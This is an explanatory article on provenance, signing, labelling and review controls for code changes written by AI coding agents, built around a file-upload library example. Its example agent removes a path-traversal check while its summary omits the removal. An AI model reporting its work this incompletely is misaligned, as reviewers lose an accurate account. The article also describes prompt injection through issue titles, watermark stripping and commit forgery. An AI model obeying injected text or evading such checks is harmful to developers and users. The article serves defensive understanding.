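# Provenance, attestation and review controls for machine-generated code changes

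## How a code change reaches its users

Software projects use provenance, attestation and review controls to decide which code changes to accept, and users rely on them to check that a program came from accepted code. Provenance is the record of where a piece of software came from and how it was produced. An attestation is a signed statement about the software, for example that a particular system built it. In review, the oldest of these controls, a person reads a proposed change and approves it or sends it back.

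Projects developed most of these controls for changes written by people. Coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run tools and propose changes with little step-by-step direction, now write a large share of code changes. In September 2026, agents drafted 110 million pull requests (proposals to merge code into a project) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

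### A fix that removes a check

In this example, a small open-source library that websites use to accept uploaded files crashes whenever a file arrives without a name. A developer on the project asks a coding agent to fix the crash, and the agent rewrites part of one function, shown here in the programming language Python. Minus signs mark the lines it removed, and a plus sign marks the line it added.

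```diff
 def save_upload(name, data):
-    target = (UPLOADS / name).resolve()
-    if not target.is_relative_to(UPLOADS):
-        raise ValueError("path outside upload folder")
+    target = UPLOADS / (name or "unnamed")
     target.write_bytes(data)
```

The fix stops the crash by saving a file without a name in the upload folder as "unnamed". But it also removes the lines that worked out where each file would land and refused any location outside that folder. Without them, a visitor can upload a file called `../settings.py`, where the two dots mean "one folder up", and overwrite the website's own settings. Programmers call this kind of vulnerability path traversal. Nobody meant any harm, but the agent's summary, "Fix crash when an upload has no file name", is accurate without mentioning that the check was removed.

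### From edit to installation

The change starts as an edit to a copy of the project's files. GitHub's agent, Copilot, can take its task from a chat or from an issue, which is a bug report or request on the project's page. It then opens a pull request and revises it in response to comments, as Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* describes.

Git, the program most projects use to track versions, stores the edit as a commit, which is a snapshot of the files with an author, a date, a message and a link to the previous snapshot. The software that makes the commit fills in the author's name from its settings. Copilot's commits list Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. They also link to the agent's session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

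The commit is now on a side branch, a separate line of development, and the project's official code is unchanged. The pull request is a proposal to merge the commit into that code. The hosting platform shows the changes line by line, and a CI workflow, an automated job on the platform, runs the project's tests. The upload library's tests pass because none of them checks for escapes from the folder. A reviewer reads the change, perhaps asks for a clearer variable name, and approves it.

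Someone with permission then merges the pull request. The main branch of a serious project is usually a protected branch, which people can change only by following set rules, such as getting an approval first. After the merge, the hole is part of the official code, but no website has it yet.

Users install a package, which a build produces from the source code that people review. A build platform sets up an environment, fetches the merged commit and the library's dependencies (the other packages it needs), runs the build steps and outputs a file. Even a ZIP archive of the source counts as a built package under the definitions of SLSA, a specification that grades how well projects protect and document their source and builds. The process that made the archive from the commit could have put something else in it. Some maintainers, the people who run a project, still build releases on their own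 laptops.

Next, a maintainer or a CI workflow uploads the package to a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The registry checks the uploader's credential, often a stored token that works like a password, and makes the file publicly available under a name and version number. Anyone who has such a token can publish a package that no reviewer has seen.

Installation often involves no human decision. The website's developers listed the upload library as a dependency long ago. Their package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages, gets the newest version they allow the next time it runs. The website's owner may not know about the library or the patch. Some packages also include scripts that run during installation, before anyone starts the installed software.

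### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Several of the later controls depend on being able to tell whether two files are exactly the same. A hash makes this cheap. It is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and a file that differs by a single byte gives one that looks unrelated. Here are the hashes that Git computes for two one-line files, the first containing the words "version 1" and the second "version 2":

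```
version 1   83baae61804e65cc73a7201a7252750c76066a30
version 2   1f7a7a472abf3dd9643fd615f6da379c4acb3e3a
```

Git identifies a file's contents by a SHA-1 hash. According to the Git manual, it hashes a small header together with the content, so a general-purpose SHA-1 tool gives a different string for the same file. Git also identifies each commit by a hash. Since every commit includes a link to the one before it, altering an old snapshot changes the identifiers of all the commits that follow.

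A hash protects users only if someone compares it with the code they receive. Developers often "pin" a component by recording the hash of the version they want, so that nobody can swap it later. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported a flaw in four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI). The flaw let the owner of a plugin's repository replace a pinned plugin with malicious code without the user clicking anything, even though the user had recorded the correct hash.

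A hash also does not identify who made a file. Digital signatures serve that purpose. The signer keeps a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the data to compute a value that nobody without the private key could produce. Anyone with the public key can check that value against the data. The check fails if a byte has changed or if the value came from a different key. A successful check links these exact bytes to that key, but it does not show whether the key's owner read the bytes before signing or whether someone had stolen the key.

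An attestation is a signed claim. For the upload library, the claim might be that a certain build service produced the file with hash H from commit C of the project's repository, the store that holds its code and history. The verifier checks that the downloaded file's hash is H, then checks the signature against the public key of a build service it trusts. It must also check that the repository named in the attestation is the expected one. Otherwise, an attacker could build a package from an altered copy of the project on the same trusted service and present an accurate attestation for it.

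An attestation gives the verifier evidence about an individual package. A company could instead restrict its systems so that only approved code can reach the registry, and infer from the settings that every package is sound. SLSA advises against relying on this because such settings are nearly impossible to get right and keep right, and because people tend to end up on the access lists anyway.

### Four separate questions

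Developers talk about "verified" or "trusted" code as though it were one property. A green "verified" badge beside a commit, for instance, is easy to take as a verdict on the code. At least four questions are in play, and a good answer to one of them settles none of the others:

- Who or what wrote the change?
- Who approved it?
- Did the installed package come from it?
- Is it safe?

Git accepts whatever author name the user enters, so authorship is easy to fake when nobody checks it. SLSA lists committing under a colleague's name as a threat, and proposes that the hosting platform record the account that logged in and submitted the commit. Coding agents also make it harder to say who the author is, because the model that generated the change, the person who requested it and the account that submitted it can be three different parties.

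Approval shows that the project consented to a change. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with access to the repository pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor. The author was a known insider, but no second person had approved the commit. SLSA cites the case as one that two-person review could have caught. It also lists two threats to review that it does not currently address: reviewers who approve changes without reading them, and reviewers who are deceived by a cleverly written change.

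Even perfect code review does not protect users from code added afterwards. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders broke into the company's build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. A simpler attack bypasses both review and the build by publishing a package directly. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the coding agent Cline, with one added line that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, on the user's machine. The rest of the package matched the previous legitimate release, according to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026).

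Users care most about whether the code is safe, and no signature can show that. Safety depends on what the code does with inputs that its author may not have considered, and on where people use it. The missing check in the upload library is dangerous on a public website and close to harmless in a script that one person runs on their own files. Reviewers, tests and analysis tools can all provide partial evidence about safety. Even if the upload patch had a correctly recorded author, a proper approval and a package that matched the source byte for byte, a visitor could still overwrite the settings file.

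### When the author is a machine

These questions are not new, but agents make them harder to answer, partly by increasing the number of changes. GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), describes record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of commits). Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports 17.9 billion pushes in the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 of them in under three hours. Andrew Lamb used to feel that every contributor was owed a careful review, because the work of opening a pull request showed commitment. A short prompt to an agent can now produce the same result, so a pull request no longer shows that commitment, but reviewing it still takes work. Lamb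 infers from the pattern that most of the new pull requests came from agents with little human checking. This is a judgement about one project, but it is hard to see how anyone could give 12 changes serious attention in under three hours.

A second difficulty is that an agent on a developer's computer typically uses the developer's identity and access, including the name in Git's settings, repository permissions and sometimes the signing key. The platform then records the developer as the author. Anyone who steers the agent gets the same access. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden text on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects, that could lead an agent to access sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

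Giving the agent its own account makes authorship clearer, but a person who controls both a bot and a personal account can propose a change with one and approve it with the other. GitHub prevents this for Copilot in repositories that require approvals. The approval of the person who requested the work does not count, according to GitHub's *Review Copilot output*, so someone else has to approve it. SLSA's *Source* requirements allow a "trusted robot" to skip two-person review, but only if no single person can influence its identity or its code. A coding agent fits that category badly because its purpose is to do what one person asks.

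An attacker can also plant commands in the bug reports, comments or files an agent reads, because a language model receives instructions and ordinary text in the same form. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Cline attacker got the npm token by putting a command in an issue's title, which an AI bot that sorted incoming issues read and carried out. Filing the issue required no access to the project. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), the package was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before it was removed.

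Platforms have partly restricted who can give instructions to a coding agent. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that Copilot responds to a comment on its pull request only if the comment mentions it by name and comes from someone with write access to the repository. This rule covers only comments, so a developer can still assign the agent an issue that a stranger wrote, and whatever the stranger put in it becomes part of the agent's task.

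### Which control addresses which question

Some of the controls below provide evidence on more than one question, so the table lists the one each control addresses most directly.

| Control | How it works | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI-written changes | A line in the commit message or a tag on the pull request names the AI tool | Who or what wrote the change? |
| Signed commits | The holder of a private key signs the commit | Who or what wrote the change? |
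| Sigstore | A public service ties a signature to an account or a CI workflow and logs it | Who or what wrote the change, or built the package? |
| Required approval | The platform blocks a merge until a second person approves | Who approved it? |
| Human review | A person reads the change and judges it | Is it safe? |
| Static analysis and AI review | Software examines the patch, usually without running it | Is it safe? |
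| Running the old and new versions on the same inputs | Testers compare what the two versions do | Is it safe? |
| Build provenance | The build platform signs a record of the source and the build | Did the installed package come from it? |
| Trusted publishing | The registry accepts uploads from a registered CI workflow in place of a stored token | Did the installed package come from it? |
| Checks at installation | The package manager tests hashes, signatures and attestations | Did the installed package come from it? |

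## Labels that say a change was written with AI

Labels require the least effort of the controls. A contributor or a tool notes, usually in the commit message, that AI helped make a change. Anyone who reads the project's history can see the note, but nobody has to prove that it is true.

### Where the label goes

Some agents commit under their own accounts, so the author field names the agent. Others add either a free-form line to the commit message, such as "Generated with Claude Code", or a trailer. A trailer is a line at the end of the message with a name, a colon and a value, which programs can easily search for. `Co-authored-by` lists a second author, and `Assisted-by` names a tool that the author used.

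If the developer of the upload library had given the crash to GitHub's Copilot, the commit would look roughly like this:

```
Author: Copilot

    Fix crash when an upload has no file name

    Save the file as "unnamed" when the browser sends no name.

    Co-authored-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.org>
    Agent-Logs-Url: <address of the session log>
```

Here the AI is the author and the human is the co-author. Claude Code usually does the reverse, with the developer as author and a line at the end of the commit message listing Claude as co-author. Anyone counting AI commits has to check both the author field and the co-author lines.

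The last trailer, which GitHub added in March 2026, lets a reviewer or a later auditor look up why Copilot made a change. Session logs can contain much that the commit leaves out. For *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) kept the full transcripts while Claude wrote a 21,000-line Python tool. In 14.3% of the events in which Claude generated code, the code contained a real error that the project's tests, also written by Claude, caught before any commit, so those errors don't appear in the project's history. The figure comes from one project and includes only mistakes that the tests could catch, but it suggests how much of an agent's work a reviewer of commits never sees. For the upload patch, a log might show whether the agent considered what the deleted check was for.

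The commit contains only the log's address. The log itself stays on GitHub, so the commit's hash does not protect its contents.

### The Linux kernel's tag

The Linux kernel introduced an AI label in early 2026, and its maintainers decided to drop it the same year. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy grew out of the 2025 Maintainers Summit, where the developer Sasha Levin asked for a documented consensus. The maintainers agreed that a human must answer for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools, and they did not want purely machine-generated submissions. Levin promised to write this down but not to enforce it, and the document came out with Linux 7.0.

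The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the `Signed-off-by` trailer, on the ground that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. By adding the trailer, a contributor certifies that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence, and accepts that the contribution and the record of it are public. The certificate doesn't cover the quality of the code or the tools used to produce it. *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits the patch to review all the generated code, check the licensing, sign off in their own name and take full responsibility for the contribution.

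For the AI's part, the document introduced `Assisted-by`. The first format named the agent and the model version, followed by any specialised analysis tools. This is the document's own example, in which coccinelle and sparse are programs that analyse C code:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The kernel's patch-checking script did not recognise the tag at first and reported a malformed email address. Levin, in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, proposed making the script recognise the tag and skip the email check. Hellström, in *[RFC PATCH] checkpatch*, wanted it to also check for a colon between agent and model. A script can check the form of such a line, but it cannot determine which model a contributor used, or whether they used one.

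On 1 July, the maintainer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`, for large language model. He argued that naming models gave proprietary companies free advertising and added little useful information. Theodore Ts'o, another maintainer, pointed out that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public (quoted in Chehab, 2026).

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, was nervous about setting policy without a consensus. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, reposted Brauner's change on 22 July and asked whether it would satisfy at least one maintainer who was deleting the tags from patches before applying them. Kernel maintainers can easily delete tags because patches arrive by email and whoever applies a patch creates the commit. A documentation change by Ojeda, in *docs*, also makes clear that maintainers may take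 or drop tags at their discretion. By August, the development version of the kernel documentation had the short form.

Jeff Layton, also a kernel developer, wanted to delete the requirement because not everyone followed it, the tag advertised AI companies, and nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, asked Layton not to, saying the tag was already useful for many patches. A counter-proposal in the same thread would have tightened the rule so that patches with significant AI-generated portions "must" have the tag.

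Layton's side prevailed on 8 October, when the Maintainers Summit in Prague decided to end the requirement, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Levin, who had written the original policy, wrote the patch to remove it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, had the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much wider. Some contributors did not know the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the requirement.

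In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) thought the change was certain to proceed, but Linuxiac noted on 16 October that nobody had merged it yet. Slashdot's headline overstates the decision. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they want this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. A separate kernel document on generated content still asks contributors to disclose code-generation tools.

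### A census of AI commits

The kernel's 10% comes from one project with an explicit rule. Khosravani and Mockus studied open source as a whole in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026). They searched an archive of more than 180 million Git repositories for four kinds of trace, then checked samples of the matches by hand to see how many were correct.

| Trace | Examples | Correct matches, October 2025 data | Correct matches, April 2026 data |
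|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account as author | OpenHands | 100% | 100% |
| A line in the commit message | Claude Code, Replit | 75% | 90.5% |
| A suffix on the developer's author name | Aider | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| A configuration file in the project | Copilot, Cursor | not tested | 92% |

Some of the wrong matches on author names were people called Claude.

For Claude Code, a search for the agent's account in the October 2025 data found 28,154 commits. Including commits identified by lines in their messages raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. The samples suggest that some of the extra matches were wrong, but even if a quarter were, the account search would have found less than 5% of the real total. A study that counts only bot accounts therefore misses nearly all of this agent's commits.

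Other agents leave almost no trace in commits. The configuration file for Copilot's in-editor assistant appeared in 92,276 projects in the December 2024 data, but fewer than 0.5% of commits had any trace of the assistant. Cursor, an AI code editor, had configuration files in 28,909 projects and no identifiable commits. A configuration file shows only that someone set the tool up, not which changes the AI wrote. The Copilot agent that opens pull requests is an exception because it commits under its own name, and the October 2025 data contain 1.1 million of its commits.

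Labels can also be lost unintentionally. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits by OpenAI's agent Codex, although Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset they used for comparison. They attribute this to squash merging, in which the platform combines a pull request's commits into one new commit, removing the agent's name. Claude Code had the opposite pattern, with 5,137 pull requests in the same dataset.

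These totals are all minimums because they exclude unlabelled AI code, and nobody knows how much of that there is. In projects with at least one labelled AI commit, the share of activity labelled as AI, excluding conventional bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

### Omitting and forging a label

A trailer is ordinary text. Before sharing a commit, a developer can delete the trailer with the same command that fixes a spelling mistake, add one crediting a tool they never used, or copy a session-log address from another commit. The author field is no more reliable, because Git does not check it. In the census, a perfect score for bot accounts means that the samples looked right to a person reading the commit and its message, as a careful forgery would.

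The commit's hash also covers the message, so nobody can change a label unnoticed once other people have copies of the commit, but the hash doesn't verify that the label is true.

False labels are less of a problem in practice than missing ones, since few people gain from pretending that a machine wrote their code. Someone who wants to avoid extra attention leaves the label out. In a reply to Brauner's proposal, a kernel developer said that when a maintainer confronts such a contributor, the contributor denies using AI, and the maintainer has no definite proof even if the patch shows many obvious signs of it.

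Tools can also apply these labels too broadly. In April and May 2026, developers argued over whether VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, should add Copilot as a co-author by default. A default label covers people who would have forgotten to disclose, but it is no longer the author's own statement. If the editor adds it to commits that the developer typed by hand, a reviewer learns only which editor the developer uses. Agents that sign their commits with a private key are harder to imitate, but anyone can still commit an agent's code as their own.

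### Detecting AI-written code without a label

If contributors will not disclose their use of AI, a project might try to tell from the code whether a model wrote it. One approach is to check for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its output and that someone with a secret key can test for.

*PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) hides the pattern in the first letters of names. Its program takes the 10 to 12 letters that most often begin names in human-written Python and uses the key to choose a "green" subset. The model is instructed to begin its variable names and comments with green letters where it can. If the code fails its tests or the pattern is too weak, the program has the model try again.

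The detector then counts the names that begin with a green letter. Suppose that 55% of names in human code do. In a file with 20 names, about 11 should be green by chance. If 17 are, the detector calculates that chance alone would produce 17 or more in about one such file in 200, and concludes that the file probably has the watermark.

The researchers tested the method on short Python exercises with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random watermarked program above a random unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The final version scored between 0.93 and 0.99. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked programs, it caught between 64% and 97% of the watermarked ones. About 90% or more of the programs still passed their tests.

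SWEET, an earlier method that changes the probabilities inside the model, scored 0.81 and 0.92 on the same two sets of exercises, and fewer than half of its programs worked. But SWEET ran on a different model, Qwen, so the watermark may not be the only cause of the failures.

The watermark survives light editing, but paraphrasing weakens it considerably. Deleting comments lowered AUROC from 0.98 to 0.95, while having another AI model paraphrase the code and rename variables lowered it to 0.71. Fahad and colleagues argue that such an attack takes substantial effort, but they used only a one-sentence instruction to a coding model. Anyone who can produce the patch with an agent can have the watermark removed the same way.

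The watermark is harder to detect in a patch than in a whole program. The fix to the upload library adds one line and introduces no new names, so the detector would have nothing to count. Even if a patch introduced three new names, all three would be green by chance about one time in six. The watermark also exists only if whoever runs the model includes the instruction. This could suit a company that wants to track its own agents' output, but an outside contributor who omits a trailer can also omit the watermark.

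Classifiers need no such cooperation because they look for signs in the code itself that a model wrote it. Khosravani and Mockus list the common signs: code that is unusually predictable to a language model, a very uniform style, and repeated sequences of words or symbols. Some researchers train their classifiers on deliberately altered code so that small edits do not cause errors. But careful human programmers also write predictable, uniform code, especially in a project with strict style rules.

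If a project uses a detector to accuse people, even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. In PromptMark's results for Claude on the harder exercises, the detector caught 71% of watermarked programs and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patches were watermarked, it would correctly flag 71 patches and wrongly flag 45, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

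### Whether labels help reviewers

Reviewers who want labels mostly want them to plan their work. Kroah-Hartman argued in July that a patch written with an LLM needs to be read differently, and that the tag was a "signal" to do so. Another reviewer used the information to decide how to review a patch and how to prioritize it, and added that any readable note at submission would work as well as a tag.

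The main objection to labels is that using them to set priority can penalize disclosure. If labelled patches go to the back of the queue, contributors who disclose AI use wait longer than those who stay silent. The kernel's patch guide included a warning that leaving the tag out "may impede the acceptance of your work", but that penalty is hard to enforce when nobody can prove that AI was involved. Reviewers who give extra care only to labelled patches will also miss the careless contributors, who are the least likely to add a label.

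The tag also held very little information. David Hildenbrand, who reviews kernel patches, could not tell whether the author of an untagged patch had used AI, or how the author of a tagged one had used it. Another participant asked how much help should count, since the same tag covered a patch generated from a single prompt and one whose author had carefully reviewed the model's work. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works on the kernel's development tools, had an agent add a few words on what it had done, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which a reviewer can act on if it is accurate.

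Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejects judging contributors by their tools and asks only that they understand their code. But he has also given a good example of disclosure. In October, he posted patches written with Claude Code and explained that the assistant had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, while he directed it and ran the benchmarks. A sentence or two like this is more useful to a reviewer than a tag. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, in the patches, according to Slashdot.

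People also disagree about where to put that sentence. Brauner saw the tag as noise in the permanent history. Laurent Pinchart (2026) wanted the disclosure somewhere Git would not store it. He pointed to Kubernetes, a large project for running software on clusters of servers, which requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids AI trailers.

Keeping the label out of the history makes AI code harder to study later. Khosravani and Mockus used labels to compare how often developers undo commits. The rate was 1.1% for Claude Code and 1.6% for humans in the same projects. For OpenHands it was 1.38%, against 1.03% for humans. Such figures are a partial answer to Layton's question about what the information is for, but they cover only labelled commits, and people may give agents easier work.

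LPAR complains that when serious defects appear in the kernel, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI wrote them. The cover letters will remain in the public mailing-list archive, so an investigator could still trace a commit back to its disclosure. The tag would have made that search quicker, but only about 10% of commits were tagged, so searching by tag would probably have missed most of the AI-written code.

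## What a signature on a git commit proves

Signing a commit requires a private key, whereas anyone can type a label. How much the signature proves depends on which bytes it covers and how the verifier links the key to a person.

### Inside a commit

Suppose that Dana Reyes, the upload library's developer, fixed the crash with an agent running on a laptop, and that Git signed the result with Dana's key. Git would store roughly this text:

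```
tree <hash of the project's files after the change>
parent <hash of the previous commit>
author Dana Reyes <dana@example.org> 1796119200 +0000
committer Dana Reyes <dana@example.org> 1796119200 +0000
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 <several lines of letters and digits>
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Fix crash when an upload has no file name

Save the file as "unnamed" when the browser sends no name.
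```

The `tree` line is the hash of a list of the project's files and folders, each with its own hash. It identifies the whole project after the change. The hosting platform finds the edited lines by comparing two snapshots, because the commit doesn't list them.

The author is the person who wrote the change, and the committer is the person who created this commit. They differ when, for instance, a maintainer applies a patch that someone else emailed. The long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. The `gpgsig` header holds the signature. It is named after GnuPG, or gpg, the first signing program Git supported, but it can hold other kinds of signature too.

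### Signing and checking

The Git manual describes signing as an exchange between Git and a separate signing program:

1. Git writes the commit's text without the `gpgsig` header.
2. Git passes that text to the signing program.
3. The program uses the private key to compute a signature for those exact bytes and returns it.
4. Git inserts the signature into the text as the `gpgsig` header.
5. Git hashes the whole text, including the signature, to get the commit's identifier.

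To check a signed commit, Git removes the signature header and passes the remaining text and the signature to a program such as gpg. In the manual's example, gpg reports a good signature and then warns, "There is no indication that the signature belongs to the owner." The signature matched a key, but gpg could not confirm who owned that key.

The signature directly covers the names, the dates and the message, including trailers such as `Assisted-by`. It covers the files through their hashes. If someone put the missing path check back into Dana's commit, the file's hash would change, which would change the `tree` line, and the signature would no longer match.

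A commit signature doesn't cover the repository's name, the branch, the review discussion or the test results. Someone who controls the server could therefore point the main branch back at an older commit that lacks a security fix, and every signature would still be valid. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) describes earlier research on such attacks that proposed a signed log of developers' actions as a defence.

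### PGP, SSH and X.509

Git accepts signatures in three formats. PGP comes from email encryption, SSH from logging in to remote computers, and X.509 from the certificates that identify websites. The table draws on GitHub's *About commit signature verification* and on *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026), which examines the signatures in a very large archive of public commits.

| | PGP | SSH | X.509 |
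|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature contains about the signer | A short identifier of the key | The full public key | A certificate with an email address or other identity |
| How GitHub finds the owner | The user adds the public key to their account | The user adds the public key to their account | An authority that Mozilla's browsers trust vouches for the certificate |
| Expiry and revocation | The key can expire, and its owner can revoke it | The key has no expiry date or revocation notice | The certificate expires, and its issuer can revoke it |
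| Main attraction | Better control over old keys | Simplest to set up | An organisation can issue keys to its staff |

SSH signing is simple partly because developers can sign with the key they already use to log in to GitHub, but a thief who copies that key can both upload and sign commits. The X.509 format also works with gitsign, a tool that replaces the long-lived key with a certificate that expires within minutes.

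PGP accounts for 98.96% of the signed commits that Mockus found. This figure is weak evidence of what developers prefer, because GitHub signs many commits for its users with its own PGP key.

### The "Verified" mark

GitHub uses its accounts to solve the problem described in gpg's warning. When Dana adds a public key, GitHub records that it belongs to Dana's account. When a signed commit arrives, GitHub checks the signature against the committer's registered keys and displays "Verified" if it matches. It displays "Unverified" if the check fails, and normally nothing if the commit has no signature.

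The missing mark is easy to overlook, which helps impostors. GitHub uses the email address in a commit to decide whose profile to show beside it. Sharma and Kancherla explain how an attacker can copy a developer's address from a public project's history, enter it in Git's settings and push a commit. GitHub then shows the victim as the author, but the commit does not appear in the victim's activity feed. In 2021, someone used the names of legitimate contributors to push malicious commits to the source code of the PHP programming language.

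Users can defend themselves with vigilant mode, an optional setting described in GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*. Once Dana turns it on, GitHub marks every unsigned commit in Dana's name as "Unverified", including genuine commits that Dana forgot to sign.

GitHub's "Verified" mark can appear beside the wrong person's name. The signature comes from the committer, who can list anyone as the author. If an attacker signs a commit with their own registered key and names Dana as the author, GitHub displays "Verified" unless Dana uses vigilant mode, in which case it displays "Partially verified" because Dana has not consented to the commit.

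### What follows from a valid signature

A valid signature shows that a person or program with access to a particular private key signed the commit's exact snapshot, history and message. If GitHub has tied the key to Dana's account, we can reasonably conclude that Dana's key signed the upload patch, but much less about Dana's own involvement.

The agent wrote the patch, although the author line names Dana. Git can sign commits automatically, including those an agent makes, so Dana may never have opened the file. Anyone who stole the key could also produce a valid signature. The signature covers the vulnerable code too, and protects it from undetected changes just as it would protect a correct fix.

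Some keys do not belong to just one person. Mockus examined 32,192 cases in which one key had signed under two names that an existing map of developer identities treated as different people. In 72% of them, the names and email addresses had nothing useful in common, so Mockus concluded that two people shared the key. One person using a pseudonym would look the same in this data, so the true share may be lower.

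A signature is still useful for the upload library. If Dana denies making the commit, investigators can rule out a stranger who merely typed Dana's name, and concentrate on Dana's key and the machines that could use it. A reviewer also knows that the commit has not changed since it was signed, but still has to read the code to find the missing path check.

### Commits that the platform signs

When someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub cannot sign the commit with their private key, because that key is on their own computer. GitHub instead signs the commit with its own key, lists the user as author and itself as committer, and displays "Verified". Mockus found this one key on commits under 30.4 million author names.

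When GitHub signs a web edit, it is in effect stating that a logged-in user asked for the change. The signature is good evidence of this if GitHub's servers and the user's account are both secure. Sharma and Kancherla point out that an attacker who took over the server could alter the requested edit before GitHub signs it, and the commit would still show as verified. To prevent this, researchers have proposed a browser extension that signs web edits with the user's own key.

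GitHub also signs many merges, and the way a project merges determines whether Dana's signature reaches the main branch:

- An ordinary merge keeps Dana's commit and adds a new one that joins the two lines of development. Dana's signature stays valid.
- Squashing replaces Dana's commit with a new one, so Dana's signature cannot carry over. If a maintainer squashes on the website, GitHub signs the new commit with its own key.
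- Rebasing recreates the commits on top of the latest version of the main branch, which changes their `parent` lines and breaks their signatures. GitHub's "Rebase and merge" button leaves the new commits unsigned, because GitHub has no access to the committer's key and does not regard itself as the commits' real creator.

GitHub suggests that developers who want signed commits after a rebase do the rebase locally, sign the commits again, and push the result. In a project that always squashes, an auditor who wants to see Dana's signature has to go back to the pull request.

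Contributors who email their patches, as in the Linux kernel, lose their signatures too. Git has a partial remedy for projects that exchange whole branches. A contributor can sign a tag, which is a named pointer to a commit, and the maintainer can merge the tag. Git then copies the signed tag into the merge commit, where anyone can check the signature later.

### How GitHub's agent came to sign its commits

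The Copilot agent could not sign commits when it was released. In June 2025, safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* described how a developer had to turn off a repository's rule requiring signed commits to accept the agent's pull request. The same developer then made a commit that appeared to come from Copilot, using the agent's name and address copied from the project's history. The missing "Verified" mark did not distinguish the fake from the agent's real commits, which also lacked it.

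The developer decided to relax the rule anyway, because GitHub would sign the final merge and the organisation relied more on code review and security testing than on signatures. That is defensible for a team that reviews carefully, but GitHub's signature on the merge does not show where the merged commits came from.

In November 2025, GitHub offered a narrower solution by letting administrators exempt the agent from chosen rules that people still had to follow (*Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*). Until then, it had automatically disabled the agent in any repository with a rule that the agent could not follow. The exemption allowed the agent to work, but its commits still had no signature that anyone could check.

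In April 2026, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* announced that the agent now signs every commit, so it can work in repositories that require signatures without needing an exemption. An impostor can still put Copilot's name on an unsigned commit, but the missing signature now distinguishes it from the agent's real commits.

GitHub automatically signs other bots' commits and marks them as verified, but only if the bot logs in as itself and supplies no author, committer or signature details. Without that rule, a bot could put a person's name on a commit and still get a "Verified" mark.

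### An agent's key or a person's key

Agents on a developer's own computer usually work differently from Copilot. If Dana has set Git to sign every commit, any commit an agent makes with Git's commit command carries Dana's signature. The signing program may ask for a passphrase the first time, but it often then keeps the key unlocked for a while. Git produces the same kind of signature whether Dana wrote the fix, reviewed the agent's version or was away from the computer.

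Some hardware keys sign only when someone touches them, which prevents an agent from signing while nobody is there. The touch does less to ensure that anyone reads the code, since a person approving dozens of agent commits a day will soon touch the key out of habit.

If an agent signs with its own key, readers can tell its commits from Dana's, and if something goes wrong, Dana can revoke that key and keep using the other one. This separation depends on where the keys are stored. Copilot runs on GitHub's servers, away from the developer's key. If Dana instead runs an agent on a laptop that holds both keys, the agent may be able to use Dana's key, and Dana can use the agent's.

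Neither arrangement records who steered the agent. Copilot's signature is just as valid when the agent's task came from a stranger's bug report.

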